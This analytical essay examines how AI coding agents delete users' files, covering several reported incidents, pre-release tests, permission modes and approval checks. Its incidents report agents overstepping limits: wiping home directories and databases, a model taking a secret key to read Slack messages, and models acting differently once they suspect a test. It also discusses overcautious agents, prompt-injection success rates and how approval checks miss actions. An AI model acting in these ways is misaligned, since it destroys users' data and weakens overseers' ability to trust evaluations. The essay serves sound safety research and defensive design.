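Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Comparing these figures can't show whether bypass mode is more dangerous than other modes, because they measure different things. The 80 include people who had told the harness to always allow a command or who approved everything out of fatigue, and the 290 include 83 weaknesses that harmed nobody. If all 80 belonged to the 158 confirmed incidents, the share would be 51%. The 25% also covers only one product, in June 2026, after the team had stopped collecting reports. Many people who report a loss never mention their permission mode, so the team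 could not have counted them among the 80.

### Five incidents

Individual cases show how much detail is missing. The fullest account comes from Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data courses. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes how Claude Code deleted the live database behind those courses.

Grigorev was setting up a second website from a new laptop with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists what exists in a "state" file, but the real file was still on the old laptop. Terraform therefore started with an empty list and planned to create about a hundred resources again. The agent was in bypass mode and began creating them before Grigorev could react. While it was removing the duplicates, Grigorev brought over an archive with the real state file, and the agent unpacked it into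 the working folder. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy`, which removes everything on the list. Grigorev agreed, without realising that the list now described the live system.

Classifying this as a bypass-mode loss would record the setting correctly but might misidentify the cause. Bypass mode helped create the problem, but Grigorev accepted the command that caused the loss and would probably have approved it if prompted.

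Backups are just as hard to classify. Grigorev had nightly snapshots, but Amazon's cloud service deleted them along with the database. A survey would have counted him as having backups, even though no usable copy remained in the account. Amazon had kept a hidden copy, which it restored after about 24 hours.

The second case fits the popular picture much better. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes what happened after a user asked the agent to copy a code repository onto a Windows PC. The agent issued a recursive delete command in case an old build folder had not been fully cleared. According to Cursor's staff, Windows mangled the quotation marks as the command passed from one shell to another, so the deletion spread far beyond the folder. The user lost the contents of the desktop and the Documents folder, including scripts for a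 business.

That user had set Cursor to run every command without asking and had no backups. But they had subscribed for over a year and said the model had never done anything remotely like this before. Until that day, they would have described an experience much like Akita's.

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clean up temporary files left by agents. Tom's Hardware reports that the model, Claude Fable, started a safety review of its own script, and Anthropic's safeguards flagged the work as risky and switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика*, Opus 4.8 correctly treated the home directory as a dangerous target and tested the script against it, but then reused the same variable in the final clean-up and deleted the directory.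 Guillemot had no daily backup, but recovered some of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

The article suggests that the newer model might have caught the error, but nobody has tested this. The switch between models makes it harder to estimate failure rates by model, because a developer that recorded only the model the user had selected would attribute the error to the wrong model.

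TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a September case in which a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had given the agent eleven tasks and told it to leave the originals alone. The first ten went well, which rules out only failure rates above about 26%. The eleventh involved a test folder with 614 links to the real files, and when the agent cleared the folder, it followed the links and deleted the real files. The deletion also destroyed the local Git history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

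In another August case, a user asked an agent for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent was working in a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`. It mistook the user's real profile folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place and deleted it.

| Incident | Permission mode | Machine | Backup | Outcome |
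|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev's database | Bypass, but Grigorev agreed to the command | New laptop with access to a live system | Snapshots, which went with the database | Full recovery after about a day |
| Cursor user's PC | Auto-approve for every command | Windows PC used for a business | None | Desktop and Documents lost; later recovery unknown |
| Guillemot's home directory | Unknown | Developer's own computer | No daily backup | Partial recovery |
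| 48,218 working files | Unknown | Windows computer with live project files | Local Git history, also destroyed; any other copy unknown | Unknown |
| Windows profile folder | Unknown | Windows computer, contents unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the Cursor case clearly combines all three parts of the risky configuration. Two of the five incidents took place in bypass mode or its equivalent, and the accounts of the other three omit the mode, so the true share could be anywhere from two-fifths to all. Journalists tend to leave out the user's settings because the command and the agent's apology make a better story.

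### Missing denominators and selective reporting

Like July's reports, even complete records of every public incident would not give a loss rate. People don't post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we don't know the denominator, which is the number of sessions in which the same thing could have happened.

Public reports can also give a skewed picture of the damage, because people may be more likely to report losses they can't undo. Suppose the invented release reaches 100 million sessions and causes 325 damaging actions, 140 of them (43%) permanent. If people publicly report one in ten permanent losses and one in a hundred of the others, there will be about 16 reports, 14 of them about permanent losses. A researcher who counted them would conclude that 88% of the damage was permanent. The share of damage from bypass users would also look too high, at 87% instead of 77%, because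 they have fewer backups and so more of their losses are permanent.

Prominence also distorts the picture, because well-known users can attract press coverage even when they recover their data. Grigorev, whose courses have had more than 100,000 sign-ups, got everything back, and *Fortune* still reported the loss and recovery in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026). William Baude also recovered his lecture notes, and the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва covered the story in *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*. The anonymous Cursor user, who had no backup, posted about the loss on a support forum.

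Incident databases can repeat these distortions and make them look more authoritative. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Grigorev lost two and a half years of data. A researcher who relied on that sentence would record a permanent loss, although the data was offline for roughly a day. Victims can overstate the damage too. The owner of the Windows profile folder wrote that Claude had wiped the "entire drive", but the command they quoted targeted one user's folder.

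Underestimates of harm are harder to detect. Some people never discover that an agent has overwritten a file, and others notice the loss but blame themselves or their disk. Zhong and colleagues could not have counted losses that nobody noticed or wrote about, so their 10% figure for late discovery is probably too low.

A developer is better placed than outside researchers because it can start from the sessions. It could have the harness flag every command that removed more than, say, a thousand files or touched the home directory, then ask a random sample of those users whether they had wanted the deletion and whether they got the files back. The numerator would come from the flagged sessions, and the denominator would be all sessions. If the survey implied 200 unwanted deletions in a month and only four had been reported publicly, the developer would also know that public reports covered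 about 2% of them.

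## Building tests that match risky configurations

A developer can ask users about unwanted deletions only after releasing the agent. To learn about such losses earlier, it has to test the agent in an environment where deletions do no harm. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this testing, but mostly in environments that resemble a company's code repository more than a personal laptop.

### OpenAI's destructive-actions test

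OpenAI tests for accidental destruction by giving a model a task in a workspace where testers have planted changes and data that represent the user's work. The testers choose this material to get in the model's way. OpenAI publishes one score for leaving the planted work alone and another for both leaving it alone and completing the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
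|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI described Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote the user's work in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so Sol did this about 40% more often. OpenAI did not give the number of runs. With 100 per model, chance could easily produce a five-point gap, but with 1,000 it probably wouldn't. Neither percentage predicts how often users will lose work, because the testers set out to provoke mistakes.

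The test covers overwritten work in the task's workspace, but not a clean-up that reaches the home directory or a shell that misreads a path. OpenAI also doesn't report results by permission mode, and the scores don't separate overwrites the user could undo from those they couldn't.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training the model on a very similar task, in which it had to undo its own changes after a long session while protecting simulated user work. A model can learn to recognise its own edits and still be wrong about which folders it created, so a higher score on this test might not have prevented the July deletions.

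### Replaying real sessions

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that starts from ordinary use. For a chatbot, OpenAI's researchers proceed as follows:

1. They pick messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
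3. An automated audit searches the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Other models count how often each known kind occurs, and the researchers treat the result as a forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

Agents are harder to simulate because their responses include commands. If an unreleased model ran those commands on live systems, it could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools. This simulator has access to the original session, so it can return the same result for the same command. It also has a copy of the code from the time of the session, in a container where it can run commands. It can search a database of past commands and their results, and it can read network services but not change them.

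To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real session and the simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the simulation half the time. It picked the simulation in 11.6% of comparisons with none of the extra information, and in 49.5% with all of it. That test used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran a simulation that also used internal sessions. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.5 in April. The April test used an older model as the judge, so the simulation may not have become any less realistic.

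Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from the chat version of the method were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Accidental deletions also depend on how tools behave, so they could be just as hard to forecast.

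The choice of sessions causes another problem. Williams and colleagues could use only sessions for which they had the full state of the code. A session on a cluttered machine with no version control is hard to reconstruct, so the sample probably leaves out many of the sessions in which a loss would be permanent. They also describe copying the code, including files that Git doesn't track, but not the rest of the employee's computer. If an agent deleted the home directory in such a container, it would not delete the personal files, such as photographs and tax records, that could be lost on the real computer.

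### The follow-up for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, repeats the comparison on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, the level for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the models were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. On 22 September, OpenAI added results for a separate model, GPT-6 Sol, which received 42 flags on 50,319 tasks, against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is less certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40.

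These results are encouraging, but severity 3 covers much more than deletions, so they don't show how much less likely Astra is to delete someone's files. In one published example, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Flags for searching for credentials rose even though the total fell.

OpenAI again warned that the simulation mainly concerns risk inside the company. It may soon be able to check how well the results apply to customers' use, because it now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. It could grade a sample of customers' sessions in the same way, sort them by permission mode, and compare its internal forecast with what happened in Full Access.

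### Starting closer to the accident

Replaying a random sample is an inefficient way to find rare accidents. If an agent issues a destructive command once in 100,000 tasks, a run of 54,218 tasks has about a 58% chance of containing no such command. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from sessions where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million sessions, and 90% of the failures happen during clean-up tasks, which make up 1% of use. A random sample of a million sessions would contain 0.1 failures on average, while a million clean-up sessions would contain nine. The developer would need records of 100 million sessions to find that many clean-ups, and would still learn almost nothing about the other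 10% of failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test based on Claude Code sessions by Anthropic staff. According to *Claude Code*, a summary page about the product, Anthropic took sessions in which a model had behaved destructively, cut each one just before the destructive action, and had two models continue from there. In sessions from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 acted destructively about 40% of the time and Mythos Preview about 15%.

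At those rates, about 46 runs with each model would usually be enough to detect the difference. A developer would need millions of ordinary sessions to compare two models that fail once or twice in 100,000. But the percentages describe only situations in which an earlier model went wrong. If the new model makes a new kind of mistake, the old sessions may never trigger it.

Anthropic also tests for destructive actions on imitation production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the same summary, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The failures in this test are more like losing a company database than losing a home directory.

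### Synthetic cases

When Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI evaluated Auto-review, they acknowledged that traffic from the company's own staff "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". They therefore added synthetic cases, and Auto-review refused 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent was about to transfer data, weaken security or do something irreversible.

OpenAI later described how it made such cases for dots, its always-on agents. It took real sessions from employees and had GPT-6 Astra make small edits that turned a permitted action into a forbidden one, for instance by removing the part of the user's message that allowed it. Each category, including destructive actions, had 30 cases. Thirty cases are enough to find an obvious weakness but too few to measure precisely how often a good reviewer stops forbidden actions. If a reviewer stopped 27 of the 30, its true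 rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

These edits change what the user authorised, but the session still takes place in an employee's working environment. An edited session can test whether a reviewer notices that nobody asked for a deletion, but not what someone with no backup would have lost. To test that, the developer also needs unusual machines, such as ones without backups.

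### The same model in different modes

A test commissioned by Anthropic shows how much the permission mode can matter. The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, on versions of Claude Code and Codex publicly available on 17 July 2026. The table gives the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeded.

| Agent | Bypass mode | Automatic approval check |
|---|---|---|
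| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |

A developer that had tested Sol only with Auto-review would have underestimated the rate in Full Access by a factor of more than three. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reviewer, because Full Access also removes the sandbox.

The comparison between companies is weaker than the one between modes. Anthropic paid for the test, and the testers ran Sol at a higher reasoning setting than the Claude models. They also used their own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. But the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, which should not have favoured Anthropic. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of these points explains why the same model did much worse in Full Access.

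The results are about attacks, and a permission mode might make less difference to accidents. Some evidence on accidents comes from OpenAI's tests in imitation workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources make mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases, but in none when it was given a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions to get the user's approval before consequential actions. So a change outside the model made a difference here too, although the policy is an instruction and not a permission mode. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions with or without the policy. That could mean the policy no longer matters for such a model, or only that the cases have become too easy.

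### Building a lived-in machine

None of these tests puts an agent on a computer with ten years of somebody's files. A developer could do this safely by copying a virtual machine before each run and discarding the copy afterwards. The agent's commands would really run, so variables, links and quotation marks would behave as they do on a user's computer, and the test wouldn't rely on a language model to imitate them.

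The machine should contain the things that have turned small mistakes into large losses:

| What to put on the machine | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Links from a test folder to real files | A clean-up that follows the links and deletes the originals |
| Several shells, including a Unix-style one on Windows | Paths and quotation marks that change meaning between shells |
| Tasks that give the agent a reason to change `HOME` | A deletion that hits the real home directory |
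| Projects without Git, and others with weeks of uncommitted work | Losses that version control cannot undo |
| Old configuration files containing passwords | Use of credentials that the user never offered |
| An attached backup disk and a folder that syncs to the cloud | Deletions that reach the copies too |

The test environment should also contain many files unrelated to programming, such as photographs, tax documents and a half-finished novel. Some folder names should be misleading, because people do keep important files in folders called `tmp` or `old`, and an agent that judges folders by their names will misjudge some of them.

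The developer shouldn't copy a real person's disk to build the test machine. Volunteers could run a program that reports only totals, such as the number of files, the depth of the folders and the share of projects without Git. The developer could then invent files to match. The passwords on the machine should open accounts on imitation services inside the test network, so that the developer can see when an agent uses one and no real account is at risk. The machine should have no route to the real internet.

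One such machine would not be enough, because a model could do well on it through some accident of how the folders are arranged. The developer should generate many varied machines and keep some out of training.

An outside laboratory could also build these lived-in machines, since it would need only the public version of the agent and some believable files. That is an advantage over replaying private sessions. Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found this less accurate than replaying OpenAI's own data but still informative. They caution that agents would need separate validation.

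### Running ordinary tasks in every mode

The tasks should be things people ask agents to do, such as freeing disk space, moving a project to a new folder, repairing a failed installation or making a backup. The developer should run each task in every permission mode, starting from an identical copy of the machine each time. If only the mode changes, a difference in the results is much easier to interpret.

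Tests of modes that ask for approval need a scripted user to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a script that agrees to everything is closer to normal behaviour than one that checks every command. A second script could refuse anything that deletes files outside the project. Comparing the results from the two scripts would show how much the mode depends on an attentive user.

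Some test runs should have no human present, because an agent that is safe because it asks questions may not be safe when nobody is there to answer, such as overnight. In simulated cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI describes, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

The test should also include long sessions. When OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks on the same system, the share of samples with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% with five tasks in the middle of the series to 19.7% with ten. None of the oversteps was severe. Part of the rise comes from having more chances to go wrong in a longer series, but users' sessions are long too. Using a fresh machine for each short task would hide the problem.

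Suppose the developer runs 100 tasks in five modes on four kinds of machine, and repeats each combination three times. That comes to 6,000 runs, which is affordable but far too few to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary sessions. The developer should therefore favour tasks that involve deleting, moving or replacing things, and should present the results as a comparison between configurations. Turning the results into a forecast would require data from real use.

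### Scoring permanent loss

The developer should score the disk and not the agent's report, because agents often fail to mention damage. It can compare the machine before and after each run and list every file that has changed or disappeared. It then removes from the list the changes that the task required, and tries to recover the rest with whatever that machine offers, such as the recycle bin, Git, the cloud service or the backup. Whatever it can't recover is permanently lost:

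permanent loss = total value of the files that the agent had no authority to change and that recovery did not restore

Recovery has to come after the damage, because the damage can reach the backups, as it did with Alexey Grigorev's snapshots.

The developer should assign the values before the run. A build folder that a program can recreate is worth nothing, an afternoon's uncommitted work is worth the time needed to redo it, and the only copy of the family photographs is worth much more. Anthropic has graded real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 that accounts for reversibility, where 0 is a reversible action in the local workspace, 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic also separately grades how explicitly the user asked for the action, which would be useful here. But the scale is built around company losses,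 so it is unclear how to score damage to a personal laptop.

Leaks need a separate count, because an agent can send a password to an outside service without changing any file on the disk.

Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` during a clean-up, in a harness that doesn't recognise the command as dangerous. The same mistake leads to very different scores:

| Configuration | Damage | Permanent loss |
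|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode, empty container | Almost none | None |
| Bypass mode, lived-in machine, no backup | The whole home directory | Nearly everything in it |
| Bypass mode, lived-in machine, backup kept elsewhere | The whole home directory | Work since the last backup |
| Sandbox, project with a remote copy | At most the project folder | Recent uncommitted work |
| Sandbox, project without Git or a backup | At most the project folder | Possibly the whole project |

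The developer should publish a separate result for each configuration, because an average of these rows would describe nobody's experience. Each result should include the number of runs, or "not tested" if there were none. The developer should also list the destructive commands that the sandbox or a reviewer stopped. OpenAI already publishes some results as a curve across reasoning settings because a single score would hide the differences. It could do the same for permission modes.

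One run of the model can sometimes fill several rows. Once the agent has issued a destructive command, the developer can repeat that command on copies of the machine with different backups and see what survives. This works only until the agent would have received a different result and done something else.

### If the model recognises the test

An agent might behave well on a lived-in test machine because it recognizes the test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort sessions into real use and tests, the model labelled almost all of the ordinary tests correctly. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

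Newer models may be more likely to recognise a test. In the simulation of internal Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion only catches awareness that appears in a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

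Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found even more awareness in its own scenarios. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances of an earlier cybersecurity incident and found that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model may be careless with files it believes aren't real. But the developer can't simply discard those runs. The UK AI Security Institute points out that in real incidents, models have wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

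A developer could measure the effect by changing a clue that should make no difference. It could name one copy of the machine `eval-vm-03` and another `annas-laptop`, and leave everything else the same. If the agent attempts fewer destructive commands on `eval-vm-03`, it is probably behaving better because it suspects a test. If it attempts more there, it may be assuming the files aren't real. The developer should count attempts rather than losses, because attempts are more common, so a difference will show up sooner.

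Small inconsistencies can also reveal that a machine is invented. Ten years of photographs that all appeared on the disk in the same minute would look odd to an agent that lists files by date. The developer could ask a separate model to distinguish the invented machines' file listings from real ones shared by volunteers, then fix whatever clues the model finds.

### If the test rewards needless caution

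An agent that refuses to change anything will never delete a home directory, so a developer that trains or selects models only to avoid permanent loss may end up with one that asks before deleting every temporary file.

OpenAI's combined score in the destructive-actions test is a partial defence, because a model gets no credit for protecting the user's work if it fails the task. GPT-5.5 left the planted work alone more often than Sol did, but completed no more tasks while doing so. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 protected the work without completing the task in 44% of runs, and Sol in 39%. The scores don't show whether those failures came from excessive caution or inability.

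Matched tasks would better distinguish sensible agents from overcautious ones. For every task in which a deletion would be a mistake, the developer can write a near copy in which the user has clearly asked for it. For example, in one version the user wants more disk space and the folder called `old` holds the only copy of a thesis. In the other, the user says that the folder is a duplicate and asks the agent to delete it. A sensible agent checks or asks in the first case and deletes the folder in the second, while an overcautious one hesitates in both. OpenAI already tests for a similar problem, where a model asks for confirmation even though the task is clear and no rule requires it.

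The developer should also test any new safeguard on ordinary sessions. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real internal traffic, which suggests that its 90.3% success on the synthetic cases didn't come from refusing everything. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of every 10,000 actions go to the reviewer and it denies seven, or about one in every 1,400 actions. If it approved only 95% of requests, it would deny 36, or about one in every 280 actions, and long sessions would run into refusals much more often.

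That would be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. If people who receive a more cautious model switch to bypass mode more often than similar people who still have the old one, the new model may cause more losses even if it does well in every row of the test.

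## Choosing default permissions and protections

A strict default can make users less safe if its interruptions lead enough of them to turn on bypass mode. Someone who would have accepted a mild restriction may end up with none. A developer therefore has to judge a default by how people respond to it as well as by what it blocks.

Suppose a strict default stops 99% of destructive actions but is so irritating that 30% of sessions run in bypass mode. Of every 1,000 destructive actions the agent attempts, 300 occur in bypass mode and go through, and 7 of the other 700 get past the default, for a total of 307. Suppose a milder default stops only 85%, but only 10% of sessions bypass it. Then 100 actions go through in bypass mode and 135 in the other sessions, for a total of 235. The strict default would be safer only if fewer than about 23% of sessions bypassed it.

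### Why people turn protections off

Trębacz and colleagues describe this problem in Codex, where many of the actions that need approval are mundane, such as a network request or a simple Python script. Some frustrated users switch to Full Access. Others write rules that let whole families of commands run outside the sandbox, or they approve commands without understanding them. Usage data would show a switch to Full Access, but careless approvals would look the same as careful ones.

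One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent "couldn't create any files without running python scripts". A day later, while the agent was downloading source code to the C: drive, the user asked it to move the code to the D: drive, which had more space. Partway through, the agent found that Git had disappeared from the computer and began looking for another copy so it could continue. By the time the user restarted the machine, about 240 GB of files were gone. The user tried four recovery tools, but nearly all the recovered files were corrupted.

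This user was not especially drawn to risk and only wanted an agent that could create files, so a cautious person could easily have made the same choice.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar case among their 290 reports. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because, according to Anthropic, its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards bypassing them altogether.

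These cases support OpenAI's explanation, but they can't show how many people switch to bypass mode because the default is strict. To find out, a developer could randomly assign new users a strict or a looser default and compare how many in each group are in bypass mode a month later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

### What people catch when they approve each action

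Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything. A plan explains the work in ordinary language, usually before the work starts, while a permission prompt shows a command and may come after dozens of others that day. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

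Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured attention more directly. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approval check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

The testers would have added little protection as a second check after auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, up from 937 with auto mode alone, and let 110 through.

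Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions were artificial. The testers had less reason to be careful because none of their own files were at stake, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The planted command was also unrelated to the task, so an automatic check that compares each action with the user's request could probably catch it more easily.

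Even if people were five times as vigilant with their own files, they would stop only 68% of the dangerous commands, still well short of 89%. However, the experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. To judge whether auto mode is a good default, we also need to know how often it blocks harmless work.

### What an automatic check misses

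Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from staff sessions and missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real overeager actions. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That sample also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Anthropic has since moved the check to a newer model, which may do better.

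In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server, when the user only wanted a tidier pull request (a set of proposed code changes). This mistake is hard to eliminate because requiring explicit permission for every step would interrupt people as often as manual approval does.

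Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. A person would have to stop 83% of those 52 actions to match the check. The testers' results suggest that few people manage this for long, though an engineer changing a live database may pay much closer attention than someone on their fiftieth prompt of the day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

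A developer can at least improve an automatic check for all users at once, which it can't do with their attention. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave auto mode's check more information about the code and data it was protecting. The check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's Auto-review has similar limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 99.3% of synthetic actions in which an attacker's instructions led the agent to run malicious code, expose secrets or upload data. When they included deletions and data tampering, the figure dropped to 90.2%. They say the reviewer approved most of the missed actions because it judged the damage not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. But during testing, people and other AI systems found ways to mislead the reviewer, and OpenAI does not expect this kind of check ever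 to offer a guarantee.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

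These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the order. If they had flagged both kinds equally often, manual sessions would have been about 2.6 times as likely to contain serious harm.

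The users may also have differed, since most people in auto mode at that time had probably chosen it and could have been more careful or experienced than people who kept the old default. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, which would have given the agent more chances to cause harm. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but the experiment is stronger evidence because both reviewers reviewed the same commands.

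### Comparing the four choices

A sandbox can protect the user even when nobody recognises a command as dangerous. However, Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability.

The better response to such trouble is usually to widen the sandbox rather than turn it off. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits that users control on macOS, Linux and Windows. Full Access opened the whole computer to the agent, but the user who wanted source code moved to the D: drive might have needed to grant only permission to write to one folder there.

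| Choice | Protection | Interruptions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Depends on attention; testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Frequent, for most edits and commands | Careless approvals; commands that don't show what they will do |
| Sandbox | The operating system blocks changes outside permitted folders | Requests to leave the sandbox | Damage inside the project; leaks of files the agent can read; a harmful command that the user lets out |
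| Automatic approval check | Stopped about 83% of 52 real overeager actions | Few; it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions | Dangerous actions that the check believes the user wanted |
| Bypass mode | Only the harness's few built-in refusals | Almost none | Nearly anything the user could do by mistake |

A user can combine a sandbox with an automatic check, as Auto-review does, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The sandbox confines routine commands without judging them, and the check handles requests to act outside it. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer checks 720 actions and refuses seven. The agent then finds a safer alternative in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720.

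Claude Code's auto mode can also run with a sandbox, but Zhong and colleagues list it as something the user has to turn on. Without the sandbox, more commands depend on the automatic check, and a mistaken approval can affect anything the user can access. Using both is therefore a better default than using either alone, provided the sandbox allows enough ordinary work that people leave it on.

An automatic check can itself become annoying. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. That saves time, but a question such as "Do you mean the local copy?" would sometimes have prevented a mistake.

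### Reaching people who have already chosen

A new default mostly affects people who have never changed the setting. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for most interactive Claude Code sessions, but people who had already chosen another mode keep it unless they agree to switch. Bypass mode accounted for a quarter of interactive sessions before the change, and some of the people using it will have saved it as their preference.

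The developer can still make the safer mode easier to reach when users get tired of approval prompts. When Claude Code asks for approval to run a shell command, it can offer an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, which takes one keystroke and gives the user most of the relief they want. Bypass mode takes more effort because, according to Anthropic, a user can't enter it from a session that started without it enabled and has to quit and start again.

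Price can also push people towards a less safe mode. Auto mode uses extra computation to check actions. When Anthropic changed the default, it stopped charging subscribers on its individual and team plans for these checks. If the safer mode had used up their allowance faster, they would have had another reason to turn it off.

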